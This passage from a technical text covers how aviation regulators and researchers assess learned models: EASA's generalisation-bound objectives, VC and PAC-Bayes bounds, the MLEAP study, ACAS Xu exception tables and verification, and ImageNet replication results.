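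Engineers usually draw the development of aircraft software as a V. Requirements run down the left arm, from the aircraft to the code, and verification runs up the right arm. The first project turned the V into a W. In the middle, the team trains a model and tests it on the development computers. The team then converts the model to run on flight hardware and tests it again, because the conversion can change the model's responses and invalidate guarantees that held before it.

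EASA published its first guidance, a concept paper for systems that assist people, in December 2021. Issue 02 followed in March 2024 and added systems that share tasks with people and can act under their supervision. EASA describes the paper as an early view of what applicants can expect, and may refer to it in individual certification projects until formal rules exist.

### Four objectives

Issue 02 contains a long list of numbered objectives. Four of them connect generalisation with safety.

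| Objective | What the applicant should do | When |
|---|---|---|
| SA-01 | Assess the safety of every subsystem that uses AI, and address whatever is specific to machine learning | Throughout development |
| LM-04 | Provide quantifiable generalisation bounds | While preparing for training |
| LM-09 | Measure the trained model's performance on the test data and document the result | After training |
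| LM-14 | Verify the anticipated generalisation bounds on the test data | After training |

EASA addresses error rates in its suggested methods for meeting SA-01, not in the wording of SA-01 itself. The applicant should choose metrics that show how reliable the model is. If the safety assessment needs numbers, these metrics should give a conservative estimate of how often each kind of failure will happen. One suggested method is to add the bound on the generalisation gap to the training error and use the total as an estimate of the true error in operation.

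Suppose the safety assessment permits an error of 5% and the network gets 2% of its training examples wrong. If the bound on the gap is 2 percentage points, the estimate is 4% and the network passes. A bound of 10 points raises the estimate to 12%, so the network fails even if its true error is only 3%. EASA foresees this problem, and the applicant can either restrict the learning process to get a tighter bound or redesign the system to tolerate more errors. Pai's rule of 6 detections in 12 images is an example of such a redesign.

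EASA allows a learned model to have a failure probability, which departs from its own practice for ordinary software, as Pai departed from American practice. But EASA acknowledges in a footnote to Issue 02 that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging, and it warns in the text that these errors are averages. The runway sign detector showed how an acceptable average can hide clustered failures. EASA advises applicants to look for parts of the operating domain where errors concentrate, and to check that supposedly independent components do not fail together. This is good advice for the weak point in Pai's derivation, although Issue 02 doesn't quantify it.

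For LM-04, EASA uses the absolute value of the generalisation gap. A bound on it consists of a tolerance ε and a small probability δ, such that

probability (gap < ε) > 1 − δ.

The probability is over the draw of the training set, as in the union bound. LM-04 applies before formal training, and LM-14 describes the bounds as "anticipated". So the intended order is to state ε and δ, train the model, measure its error on the test data, and check whether the gap is as small as stated.

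### How a test set wears out

The test set may not share any data point with the training or development data. EASA also warns that if a team corrects its data or changes the training settings after a disappointing test, the test set may no longer be valid, in which case the team needs a new, independent one. Cima and colleagues correct the first Daedalean report, whose wording suggested that the test set was part of the cycle of training and selection. They accept testing several models on the same data only under careful control.

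The damage from repeating a test depends on what the developers learn from each result. Suppose there are 10,000 test images, the testers report only "pass" or "fail", and the developers stop at the first pass. The twentieth network then depends on the test data only through nineteen reports of failure. The developers could in principle have listed in advance the twenty networks they would submit if every earlier one failed. The union bound therefore applies with M = 20, and the margin at 95% confidence rises only from 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points.

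If the developers instead study the images that the network got wrong, and collect more training images like them, no such short list exists. The test images have in effect become development data. A company therefore has good reason to keep its test images away from its developers, or to budget for several test sets. (Researchers have measured the effect of repeated testing on public image collections, with results that come later.)

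### A bound based on the size of the network

The example formula in Issue 02 goes back to work that Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published in 1971. The union bound counts the candidate models, which is impossible if there are infinitely many. Vapnik and Chervonenkis instead counted the different ways a family of models can label a set of inputs. The VC dimension, d, is the largest number of inputs for which the family can produce every possible yes-or-no labelling. Straight lines on a sheet of paper, for example, have a VC dimension of 3, because they can separate three suitably placed points in all 8 ways but can never separate four points in all 16 ways.

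With n training examples, the formula in Issue 02 is

gap < √( (d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n ).

More data makes the bound tighter, and a richer family makes it looser. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), a research report for EASA, includes a network with about 7 million weights that detects dents in aircraft. If its VC dimension is also 7 million, which is probably low for a deep network, the formula gives these margins at 95% confidence.

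| Training images | Bound on the gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 86 |
| 100 million | 48 |
| 1 billion | 20 |
| 10 billion | 7.5 |
| 585 billion | 1.2 |

Below 3.5 million images the logarithm is negative and the formula does not apply, yet engineers routinely train networks of this size on far fewer images. EASA's Issue 02 states that such bounds are often too large for neural networks without an unreasonable amount of training data, although it allows that sharper ones may become available. By contrast, about 10,400 independent test images give a margin of 1.2 points for a finished network of any size.

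### Networks that fit random labels

Better mathematics cannot fix a bound of this type. Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues showed why in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017). They took a standard set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes and replaced the correct labels with random ones, so a picture of a frog might be labelled "truck". Standard image networks still learned to reproduce every label in the training set, but on new images they did no better than guessing, which gives an error of about 90% with ten classes.

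A VC bound holds for any relation between images and labels, including none. For a given network design and 50,000 images, the same limit ε on the gap therefore applies to both correct and random labels. Random labels produce a gap of about 90 points, so ε must be at least that large for both, even though the best network trained on the correct labels had a gap of only about 11 points. The same problem affects any bound that depends only on the family of models and the number of examples.

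A network can fit its training images and still fail on new ones even when the labels are correct. *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes six-layer networks trained on correctly labelled photographs of house numbers, with an extra term in the training objective that pushed images of the same digit apart in the network's internal layers. Accuracy on the training images stayed near 100%, while accuracy on test images fell towards 10%, again about the level of guessing. This result weakens the argument that a bound could leave out random labels because real tasks do not have them.

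So even for a real task, the family includes networks that fit the examples perfectly and fail on nearly everything else. Ordinary training does not seem to find them, but a bound that covers the whole family must hold for them too. A useful bound must therefore depend on something more specific, such as the data, the training method or the trained network. The trained network is the most informative of these, but it is not yet available when the applicant prepares for training.

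### Bounds computed after training

The union bound gives each of M candidates an equal share of the allowed risk, δ/M. The shares don't have to be equal. Someone can fix a share p(f) for every possible model f before seeing the data, provided that the shares add up to no more than 1. The margin for the model that training returns is then

√( (ln(1/p(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

A model with a large share gets a small margin, so a good allocation gives large shares to the kinds of model that training tends to produce.

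Compression bounds give larger shares to models with short descriptions. With a suitable code, a model that takes b bits to write down can have a share of 2^(−b), which contributes about 0.69b to the formula. The dent detector takes 224 million bits at 32 bits per weight, so with 60,000 training examples its margin is about 3,600 percentage points, which is useless. If a compressed version took 8,000 bits, its margin would be 22 points. But the guarantee would cover only the compressed network, so an applicant would have to install that version in the aircraft or show that the original behaves in nearly the same way.

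PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") work with a cloud of networks in place of a single one. Each time the system responds, it first adds fresh random noise to the weights. The cost depends on how much the cloud around the trained weights differs from a cloud chosen before training. Mathematicians measure this difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL. In one common form, the average error of the noisy network is at most

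training error + √( (KL + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n ),

where the training error is also an average over the noise. If the network tolerates a lot of noise, the cloud can be wide, and KL can be small. Many networks do not tolerate much. In one test by Göring and colleagues, a modest amount of noise reduced an image network's accuracy to 67%. A simple classifier that used the same network's last internal layer kept an accuracy of 84%, which suggests that the final step from that layer to the answer is the fragile part.

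The following table compares published bounds with what ordinary testing would have given. Most of the figures come from a comparison by Göring and colleagues. The row for 1,000 classes comes from *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025), by Khoat Than and Dat Phan. They divide the input space in advance and apply their bound to unmodified networks. The last column adds a margin for chance to the test error, using the normal approximation at 95% confidence and the usual test sets of 10,000 images, or 50,000 for the last row.

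| Task | Type of bound and year | Test error | Published bound | Bound from testing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | PAC-Bayes, 2017 | about 2.5% | about 17% | 2.8% |
| Handwritten digits | Compression, 2019 | about 1% | about 46% | 1.2% |
| Handwritten digits | PAC-Bayes, 2021 | about 1.4% | about 2.3% | 1.6% |
| Photographs, 10 classes | Comparison with a second model, 2026 | 5.8% | 17.4% | 6.2% |
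| Photographs, 10 classes | Nearest neighbours, 2026 | 4.3% | 12.4% | 4.6% |
| Photographs, 100 classes | Nearest neighbours, 2026 | 19.4% | 44.6% | 20.1% |
| Photographs, 1,000 classes | Division of the input space, 2025 | 30.2% | 57.9% | 30.5% |

These bounds have improved. An earlier bound for the network in the last row was 150%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%. For handwritten digits, the 2021 bound is close to the test error, although it applies to a network with noise in its weights. A bound of 12.4% might be low enough for some uses, since it happens to equal the miss rate that Pai allowed for the sign detector.

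Still, ordinary testing gives a tighter figure in every row, and a much tighter one for photographs. This comparison assumes that nobody used the test images to design the networks, which is doubtful for well-known public collections. An applicant with a private test set would not have this problem.

### Held-out data in the newest bound

The nearest-neighbour bound also depends on held-out data. Göring and colleagues compute it in four steps.

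1. They divide the training data into five parts, train a first network on four of them and keep the fifth aside.
2. The last internal layer of this network turns each image into a list of numbers. They give each image in the fifth part the most common label among its nearest neighbours in the other four, and count how often this rule is wrong.
3. They count how often the neighbour rule and the first network disagree on the fifth part.
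4. They train the final network on all five parts, and count how often it disagrees with the first network on fresh images, for which they need no labels.

If the final network gets an image wrong, then the neighbour rule is wrong about it, or the rule disagrees with the first network, or the two networks disagree. The final network's true error therefore cannot exceed the sum of these three rates. For the best network on ten classes, the measured rates were 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%, which add up to 8.7%. Allowing for chance in all three samples raises the bound to 12.4%.

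Steps 2 and 3 help researchers see why a network generalises badly, but the guarantee does not depend on them. One could instead count the first network's errors on the fifth part, and that number cannot exceed the sum of the two counts. If the fresh images in step 4 had labels, one could test the final network directly and skip everything else. Göring and colleagues place their proof in the tradition of held-out testing and see their contribution as applying such testing to the internal layers.

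The method has a practical advantage over a plain test because the final network can learn from every labelled example and the fresh images don't need labels. That could matter in aviation maintenance, for example, where an inspector has to confirm every dent.

### What an applicant could promise in advance

Issue 02 mentions that the bound can be obtained during testing, which avoids the problem of network size. EASA cites 2018 work by Kenji Kawaguchi for this and notes the drawback that the applicant needs a large test set as well as a training set. Such a margin is easy to state in advance because it depends only on the confidence level and the number of test images, not on the trained network. This currently seems the most practical way for the developer of a large network to meet LM-04.

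But it makes LM-14 awkward to apply. If the bound comes from the test set, checking it on the same test set shows nothing, so the applicant would need a second set. If the bound is calculated from the network's size, the check is almost meaningless, because any plausible test result would be consistent with a gap below 86 points. A tight bound from training data alone would make the check meaningful, but a test set large enough to confirm that bound to within a point could also measure the true error that precisely.

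The strongest reason to keep both objectives is that a failed check would be informative. If a valid bound has δ = 1% and the test result clearly violates it, either a one-in-a-hundred event has happened or an assumption is false. For example, the test images may come from a different distribution, or the data may have been prepared incorrectly. Again, this requires a bound tight enough that a test result could violate it.

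### MLEAP: three aviation systems

EASA left the details of these objectives to a research project called Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP). Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis completed the two-year project in May 2024. They applied published generalisation bounds to three systems. One transcribes air traffic controllers' radio instructions, another finds aircraft damage in photographs, and the third, ACAS Xu, helps drones avoid collisions.

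The MLEAP Consortium calculated four bounds on the generalisation gap for each system, before and after training. A value of 1 corresponds to a gap of 100 percentage points. Error rates cannot differ by more than that, so for them any bound above 1 is uninformative. The table gives the smallest of the four bounds.

| System | Weights | Smallest bound before training | Smallest bound after training |
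|---|---|---|---|
| Damage inspection (dents) | 7 million | 2,250 | 15 |
| Speech transcription | 310 million | 810 | 7 |
| ACAS Xu | about 13,000 | 0.02 | 0.008 |

In *MLEAP*, the project's executive summary, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues conclude that the bounds can be precise for moderately sized networks but are inconclusive for deep ones. This may overstate how well the method works, because ACAS Xu is an unusual case. Its networks have to reproduce existing tables of instructions, so the training data cover the whole task, and engineers can check every entry in the tables. Even there, a small gap is not enough, because the system picks the manoeuvre with the lowest predicted cost, and the costs of two manoeuvres may differ by only 1%. Small errors in the predicted costs can then lead to the wrong command, according to the report.

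The choice of bound also makes a large difference. In a separate experiment with one ACAS Xu network, the consortium calculated nine bounds after training, ranging from 0.008 to 3.6. An applicant may use the smallest, but must then give each of the nine a ninth of the allowed risk. The consortium also tried two remedies for the large share of "do nothing" instructions in the data. Eight of the nine bounds stayed the same, so they could not be used to tell whether either remedy had helped.

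The consortium dismissed the testing-based bound that EASA had suggested, arguing that infinitely many networks satisfy the theorem's conditions and so the bound becomes infinite. This looks like a mistake, because a held-out bound needs to count only the finished models that might be submitted to the test, and a single finished model counts as one. Even if a team had listed a billion candidates before the test, 10,000 test examples would give a margin of 3.4 points at 95% confidence. The testing-based bound was the only type that could have provided useful information about all three systems.

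MLEAP recommends calculating generalisation bounds before and after training, and adding other evidence to them. This includes

- statistical tests that compare several models,
- simulations of different operating conditions,
- an analysis of how the data are distributed,
- conformal prediction, and
- a review by experts of the errors that remain.

In conformal prediction, the system returns a set of possible answers. It uses held-out examples to make the set just large enough to contain the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 95%. This guarantee holds for a network of any size, but when the network's predictions are uncertain, the set may contain too many answers to help a pilot. The consortium says that the method isn't enough to assess generalisation.

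Reviewing the remaining errors may be the most valuable step, because a 5% error rate could mean scattered harmless mistakes or complete failure in one condition. Under the recommended process, the team also returns to its data if the model misses its targets, and repeats the checks when the requirements of the surrounding system change.

The report's advice that the amount of data should always exceed the number of weights seems too strict. The networks that Göring and colleagues trained on 50,000 photographs had millions of weights, and the best of them made errors on only 4.3% of the test images. The rule is a better guide to when the older bounds work than to when networks generalise.

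### From guidance to rules

EASA is preparing formal rules. In Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. EASA intends to extend the framework later to parts of aviation that the Act does not single out.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. The draft completes the technical scope set out in EASA's AI roadmap. It extends the guidance to advanced automation, where the human user may be far away or absent, and to further techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Generalisation bounds will be harder to apply to reinforcement learning because the system's actions affect its later inputs, which are therefore not independent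 samples from a fixed distribution.

When EASA published Issue 02 in March 2024, industry was still writing its own standard, ED-324/ARP6983, through a joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE. The standard describes a process for developing and certifying aeronautical products that use machine learning. It will initially cover only supervised learning that ends before the system enters service. This matches Issue 02, under which EASA does not accept systems that continue to learn in operation. The FAA instead works from individual applications and plans to develop broader standards from that experience.

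The first European approvals will have to be for less critical functions. EASA says in Issue 02 that it will initially reject learned components that need either of the two strictest development levels for airborne equipment, and that it will revisit this limit after gaining experience. The limit would exclude the version of the runway sign classifier that makes decisions for an autonomous aircraft. In January 2024, Daedalean described its traffic detection system as still on its way to certification. The company had partnered with the equipment makers Honeywell and Avidyne to bring learned systems to market.

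The restriction also limits how much evidence an applicant needs. Depending on their level, permitted components normally contribute to failures that are at worst major, limited to about 1 in 100,000 flight hours, or minor, limited to about 1 in 1,000. By the zero-failure rule, showing this directly at 95% confidence would take about 300,000 hours without a failure for the major limit and 3,000 for the minor one. A manufacturer could collect 3,000 hours with a few test aircraft, but 300,000 hours would probably require simulation, a large fleet or an argument that divides the task into smaller parts.

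## A collision-avoidance network: checking every listed input

Developers usually have to infer how a learned component will behave on inputs they have not tried. ACAS Xu, the drone collision-avoidance system in the MLEAP study, is an exception because its engineers can list the inputs and already have a reference response for each. They can run the networks on the whole list and correct every mismatch, so they have no failure rate to estimate for those inputs. But an aircraft in flight rarely matches a listed situation exactly, and the reference responses may be wrong.

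### Tables too large for the aircraft

ACAS Xu belongs to ACAS X, a family of systems that the FAA developed to prevent mid-air collisions. ACAS Xa tells pilots to climb or descend, while ACAS Xu tells an unmanned aircraft to turn. The inputs to ACAS Xu are a few numbers, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft (the intruder), its heading, the speeds of both aircraft and the previous instruction. Engineers lay a grid over the possible values, and a computer calculates a score for each instruction at each grid point. The scores include a large penalty for a near-collision and a small one for an alert, as Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) explain in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*. In flight, the system issues the instruction with the best score.

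These tables are too big for onboard computers. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) report that the tables need 4 GiB of memory or more, while a current flight management computer has 512 MB. Researchers therefore trained small neural networks to reproduce the tables. For one early prototype of ACAS Xu, 45 networks that take up less than 3 MB replaced a table of more than 2 GB.

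The network only has to reproduce a complete table of known examples, and it is useful only because it is smaller than the table. Developers train and test it on that same table, so overfitting does no harm.

### A network with a list of exceptions

The networks still get some entries wrong. Damour, de Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, proposed a hybrid that corrects these errors. Christensen and colleagues call this design a Safety Net.

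1. The engineers train the networks on every entry in the table.
2. They run the finished networks on every entry and compare the results with the table.
3. Wherever the two differ, they store the entry and its correct instruction in a smaller table of exceptions.
4. In flight, the software rounds the sensor readings to the nearest entry and looks for it among the exceptions. If it is there, the software issues the stored instruction. If not, it runs the network.

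Christensen and colleagues built such hybrids for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) had published these simplified systems in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* because parts of ACAS X were not public. The table gives sizes in MiB, which are slightly larger than megabytes. The totals for entries and exceptions follow from the published grid sizes and agreement rates.

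| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Entries per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Entries in total | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Entries where network and table agree | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Exceptions | about 7,500 | about 810,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

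Both hybrids return an instruction in less than a ten-thousandth of a second on an ordinary processor, and ACAS X needs only one per second.

The quality of the network affects the size of the hybrid but not its correctness. If a network got every entry wrong, the exceptions would contain the entire table. Christensen and colleagues therefore compared network designs only to save memory. The best designs had three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 nodes. Training the networks to pick the best instruction instead of reproducing all the scores also helped, and for small networks it cut the typical number of exceptions by a factor of ten or more.

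Correcting every entry also removes the need for an operational profile. If no listed input gets a wrong response, the failure probability over those inputs is zero, however often each one occurs. Nobody has to assume independent samples or choose a confidence level.

By contrast, 99.65% would be a poor measure of how often the networks alone fail in use, because it counts every table entry equally. In the tables Damour and colleagues used, 95% of the instructions for intruders more than 10,000 feet away are "clear of conflict", meaning the aircraft need not turn. Their networks agreed with the tables less often at short range, where a wrong turn is most dangerous.

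### How much memory the hybrid saves

The comparison with 4 GiB overstates the saving, because that figure is for the real ACAS X and the hybrids reproduce much smaller systems. HorizontalCAS, for example, fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, while the standard covers speeds up to 600 knots, or about 1,000 feet per second.

The flight software needs only the best instruction for each entry. A plain list with one byte per entry would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, which is less than either hybrid. The list doesn't need to store coordinates because an entry's position identifies the situation, whereas each exception in the hybrids currently takes 210 to 280 bytes. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the vertical hybrid to about 20 MiB. That would be smaller than the plain list, but packing two instructions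 into each byte would shrink the list to about 17 MiB.

The design might be more useful at full scale, but nobody has shown this yet. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a comparable grid for the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion entries for each network, compared with 53,792 here. If each network still agreed with 99.65% of its entries, it would have about 4 million exceptions. In the current format, these would take up nearly 900 MB, more than the flight computer's entire memory. A compact format would greatly reduce the storage needed for each network, but there would be many such networks.

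### Between the grid points

EASA asks applicants for a bound on the generalisation gap, and Christensen and colleagues argue that their hybrid's gap is zero by construction. They are right for the listed inputs, where the hybrid makes no mistakes, so its training error and true error are both zero.

Aircraft also fly between the grid points. HorizontalCAS lists directions in steps of 9 degrees, so rounding can change a direction by up to 4.5 degrees. For an intruder 7,000 feet away, this is a sideways shift of about 550 feet. ACAS X counts a horizontal distance of less than 500 feet as a near-collision if the aircraft are also close in height. The original tables avoid such jumps by interpolating between the scores of neighbouring entries.

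Whether the hybrid makes errors between entries therefore depends on the specification. If the specification is the instruction at the nearest entry, the hybrid is always right. If it is the interpolated instruction, the hybrid will sometimes be wrong near the boundary between two instructions, and checking the entries can't show how often. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that they depart from the original here and leave the intervals between entries to future work.

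Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, had already proposed rounding the inputs so that engineers could check them all. In support, they cite simulations in which rounding to the nearest entry still gave effective instructions. The simulations are reassuring, but a complete check was meant to replace statistical evidence of this kind. They also mention that ACAS Xu uses the scores themselves to allow for uncertain measurements. A hybrid that stores only the best instruction lacks that protection.

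Complete checking can be fast and exact. Jia and Rinard ran a network on all 860,672 points of their grid in less than a second. A tool that analysed the network's internal calculations needed 171 seconds to check one property of the larger of their two networks. The result of complete checking is exact if the engineers run the check on the software and hardware the aircraft will use, or on an accurate simulation of them. Otherwise, a small rounding difference could change the outcome where two instructions have almost equal scores.

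### Proofs about whole regions

Formal verification can check the inputs that lie between entries. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) introduced an influential early method, Reluplex, and tried it on the 45 prototype networks. Each node in these networks adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the result if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Once we know which nodes are positive, the network is a linear formula, and a standard algorithm can determine whether any input in a region violates a given property. But 300 nodes allow 2^300 combinations of positive and non-positive nodes, a number with 91 digits.

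Reluplex avoids most case splits by letting some nodes be temporarily inconsistent while it searches for a violating input. It repairs these nodes one at a time and splits the problem into two cases only when it has repaired the same node several times. In these experiments, the number of nodes it had split on at any one time stayed well below 300. If the search ends without finding a violation, the property holds at every point in the region.

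Katz and colleagues checked ten properties and proved, for example, that one network always advises a strong right turn when a nearby intruder approaches from the left. Two properties, which require some action when an intruder is directly ahead, held for all 42 networks tested. Other searches ran out of time, and one found an input for which the network contradicted the table. A network could satisfy all ten properties and still give wrong instructions on inputs they don't cover, so it still has to be compared with the whole table.

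Damour and colleagues made that comparison for regions instead of points. They divided the inputs into boxes with table entries at the corners, then checked whether the table allowed every instruction the network could give inside each box. A fast, approximate tool settled most boxes in about 15 minutes, and Reluplex and a similar tool took another two to three days on the rest. They added any box that failed the check to the exceptions.

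This guarantee is stronger than the one from 2026 because it needs no rounding, but it covers only a small part of the system. Damour and colleagues fixed both speeds and considered only aircraft at the same height, which left 304,000 boxes instead of the roughly 37 billion needed for all five continuous inputs. The test is also less strict near boundaries, because about 13% of the boxes allowed more than one instruction and the network could give any of them.

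Proofs of this kind usually treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. Katz and colleagues took precautions against rounding errors but did not guarantee that their results were free of them. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the problem persists. Under the competition's earlier rules, a tool that proved a property and a tool that presented a counterexample to it could both count as correct. The organisers tightened the rules in 2026, but results very close to a boundary can still depend on the software that runs the network.

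### When the table is wrong

A network that agrees perfectly with a table also reproduces the table's mistakes. The scores come from a simplified model of flight, and good scores do not guarantee that two aircraft will miss each other. Checking whether they will requires following the encounter over time, because each turn changes the next input.

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) worked backwards from near-collisions, second by second, to find encounters that could lead to them. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder flying in a straight line. They usually found such an encounter within a minute, even though Katz and colleagues had proved many properties of the same networks.

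In one case, a fast intruder approached a slow aircraft. The system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, about 11 miles away, but the turn came too late. An exact copy of the table would probably fail too, because the range seems too short. In another case, the system turned the aircraft back into the path of an intruder it was already moving away from. A third near-collision followed a sudden change of instruction when the intruder's direction crossed from −180 to +180 degrees. This could be a fault in the networks, which a table of exceptions would correct. Bak and Tran tested only the networks, so their results do not show how many of the near-collisions come from the table.

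Random testing would have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran also simulated 150 million random encounters in which the aircraft started at different heights, and only about seven ended in a near-collision. None of these near-collisions involved speeds as extreme as those the backward search had found.

Proving directly that the ACAS X table prevents collisions is infeasible, because Cleaveland and colleagues count at least half a trillion cases in its vertical version. They instead prove that certain regions are safe, meaning that an aircraft following its instruction there will avoid a near-collision even if the intruder manoeuvres within stated limits. Engineers can then check whether an instruction keeps the aircraft inside such a region. This tests the table against its purpose of preventing collisions, which comparing a network with the table cannot do.

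### Why camera images are different

In slides on certification, Pagetti (2022) calls ACAS Xu the "simplest situation", because the network replaces something whose correct output is known. But the developers of the runway sign detector cannot calculate from the pixels whether a photograph shows a No Entry sign, so somebody has to look at it. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) calls this kind of difficulty specifiability and lists it among seven main challenges for certification.

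There are also far too many images to check. A small image of 100 by 100 pixels in 256 shades of grey has 256^10,000 possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Rounding works for ACAS Xu because a few numbers describe the encounter and similar numbers usually require the same instruction. If engineers rounded images until only a few million remained, hardly any would still show a legible sign.

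Verification tools do work on image networks, but they usually check a narrower property. In a typical task from the competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, the tool takes one picture, such as a photograph of a sign, and tries to prove that no small change to its pixels will alter the network's answer. Even if the proof succeeds, the answer may be wrong for that picture, and the proof does not cover a photograph of the same sign taken a second later from closer up.

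## Image recognition and sepsis prediction: what fresh data showed

Developers of image classifiers and hospital alarms cannot check every input, so they rely on test samples, which must be independent of the model and representative of future use. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers checked some widely used models on fresh data. One of the best image classifiers made nearly three times as many errors on the new images as on the old test images, and a sepsis alarm installed at hundreds of American hospitals missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. Later work has explained much of the gap between the old and new results, and in both fields some of it came from disagreement about which responses were correct.

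### A second test set for ImageNet

Image recognition researchers compare their models on shared public collections. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, with 10,000 reserved for testing. ImageNet's usual version has 1,000 classes, and most papers report results on the same 50,000 images. By 2019, researchers had worked on both collections for about ten years, often choosing settings by their effect on the test results. EASA would ask an aviation company for a new test set after much less reuse of the old one.

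In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 images from the larger collection that had supplied the originals, and two graduate-student authors took the place of the original student labellers. For ImageNet, they gathered photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period, showed them to paid online workers with nearly the original instructions, and selected 10,000. They then ran published models from the previous decade on the old and new images.

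| Model | Error on old test images | Error on new test images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| CIFAR-10, a standard deep network | 6.5% | 14.8% |
| CIFAR-10, a method older than deep networks | 14.4% | 26.9% |
| ImageNet, best model | 17.1% | 27.8% |
| ImageNet, a standard deep network | 21.7% | 33.0% |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (2012) | 43.5% | 56.0% |

Every model did worse, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Chance cannot explain drops this large, because the margin of error with 10,000 images is at most about one point at 95% confidence.

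The ranking of the models hardly changed. The best ImageNet model dropped to third, and AlexNet came 64th on both sets. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports the same pattern for two newer alternatives to ImageNet, ImageNot and LAIONet, on which accuracy fell a lot but the ranking stayed stable.

A stable ranking helps researchers compare methods, but it doesn't show whether a model meets a fixed error limit. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier must get no more than 2% of images wrong. The best model passes on the old test images, where the 95% confidence interval for its error rate is 1.4% to 1.9%, but on the new ones its error rate is more than twice the limit.

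### Too many looks at the same images

Recht and colleagues divide the difference between the old and new results into three parts. The first is chance variation in the new sample, which accounts for little of the difference here. The second is the adaptivity gap, which arises when people choose models by their results on the test images. The third is the distribution gap, which arises when the new images differ systematically from the old ones.

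An invented example shows how adaptivity works. A team trains twenty networks, each with a true error of exactly 10%, and tests them all on the same 1,000 images. Chance shifts each test error by about one percentage point. If the networks' mistakes are independent, the lowest of the twenty test errors will typically be about 8.2%, although that network is no better than the others. With 10,000 images, it would be about 9.4%.

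The union bound covers this case, but it is much harder to apply when developers use each result to design the next network. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) reviews methods that restrict how people query a test set. With many of these methods, the margin grows with the fourth root of the number of queries, so 10,000 queries widen it about tenfold.

The paper bases its estimate on the length of a model's shortest description, as compression bounds do for training data. For a network that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the margin of error with 50,000 test images is 8.3 points. This is a worst case, and the actual error may be much smaller.

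The newest models lost the least accuracy on the new images. Each extra point of accuracy on the old images corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new ones for CIFAR-10, and 1.1 for ImageNet. If adaptivity had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because their designers had the most old test results to learn from. Recht and colleagues therefore consider adaptivity an unlikely cause. They concede that it could have lowered every model's accuracy by about the same amount, which the comparison would not detect.

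Textbooks interpret the result differently. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats the drop as evidence that researchers had overfitted their designs to the old test set. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) emphasises that continuing to improve on the old images was apparently the best way to do well on the new ones. The second interpretation fits the evidence better, because the first assumes that both sets of images come from the same distribution, and later work showed that they do not.

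### Photographs that were slightly harder

The online workers had to pick the photographs that showed a given object, such as a throne. Recht and colleagues call the share of workers who picked a photograph its selection frequency. Photographs with a high selection frequency are usually easier for models too. To test how much selection frequency matters, Recht and colleagues drew three test sets from the same pool of Flickr photographs and removed any wrong labels they found.

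| How they chose the photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the old test set |
|---|---|---|
| To match the old test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers picked it | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The most often picked in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

Choosing different correctly labelled photographs thus changed accuracy by 14 points, about as much as several years of progress in network design. The first row remained puzzling. The old test images had an average selection frequency of 71%, so the matched set should have been equally hard, yet it produced the largest drop.

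Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the puzzle to the small number of workers, about ten, who judged each photograph. They compared the problem to matching two piles of coins. Coins in the first pile always land on heads, and coins in the second are fair. After ten flips each, about one fair coin in a thousand will have landed on heads every time. Those coins match the first pile's record, but they will land on heads only half the time in further flips.

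Similarly, a mediocre photograph sometimes gets a generous panel. This happens more among unfiltered Flickr photographs than in ImageNet, whose creators had already discarded most of the poor ones. In a simplified model by Engstrom and colleagues, the matched set is a mixture of the intended distribution and the unfiltered one. With n workers per photograph, the unfiltered share is

c / (n + c),

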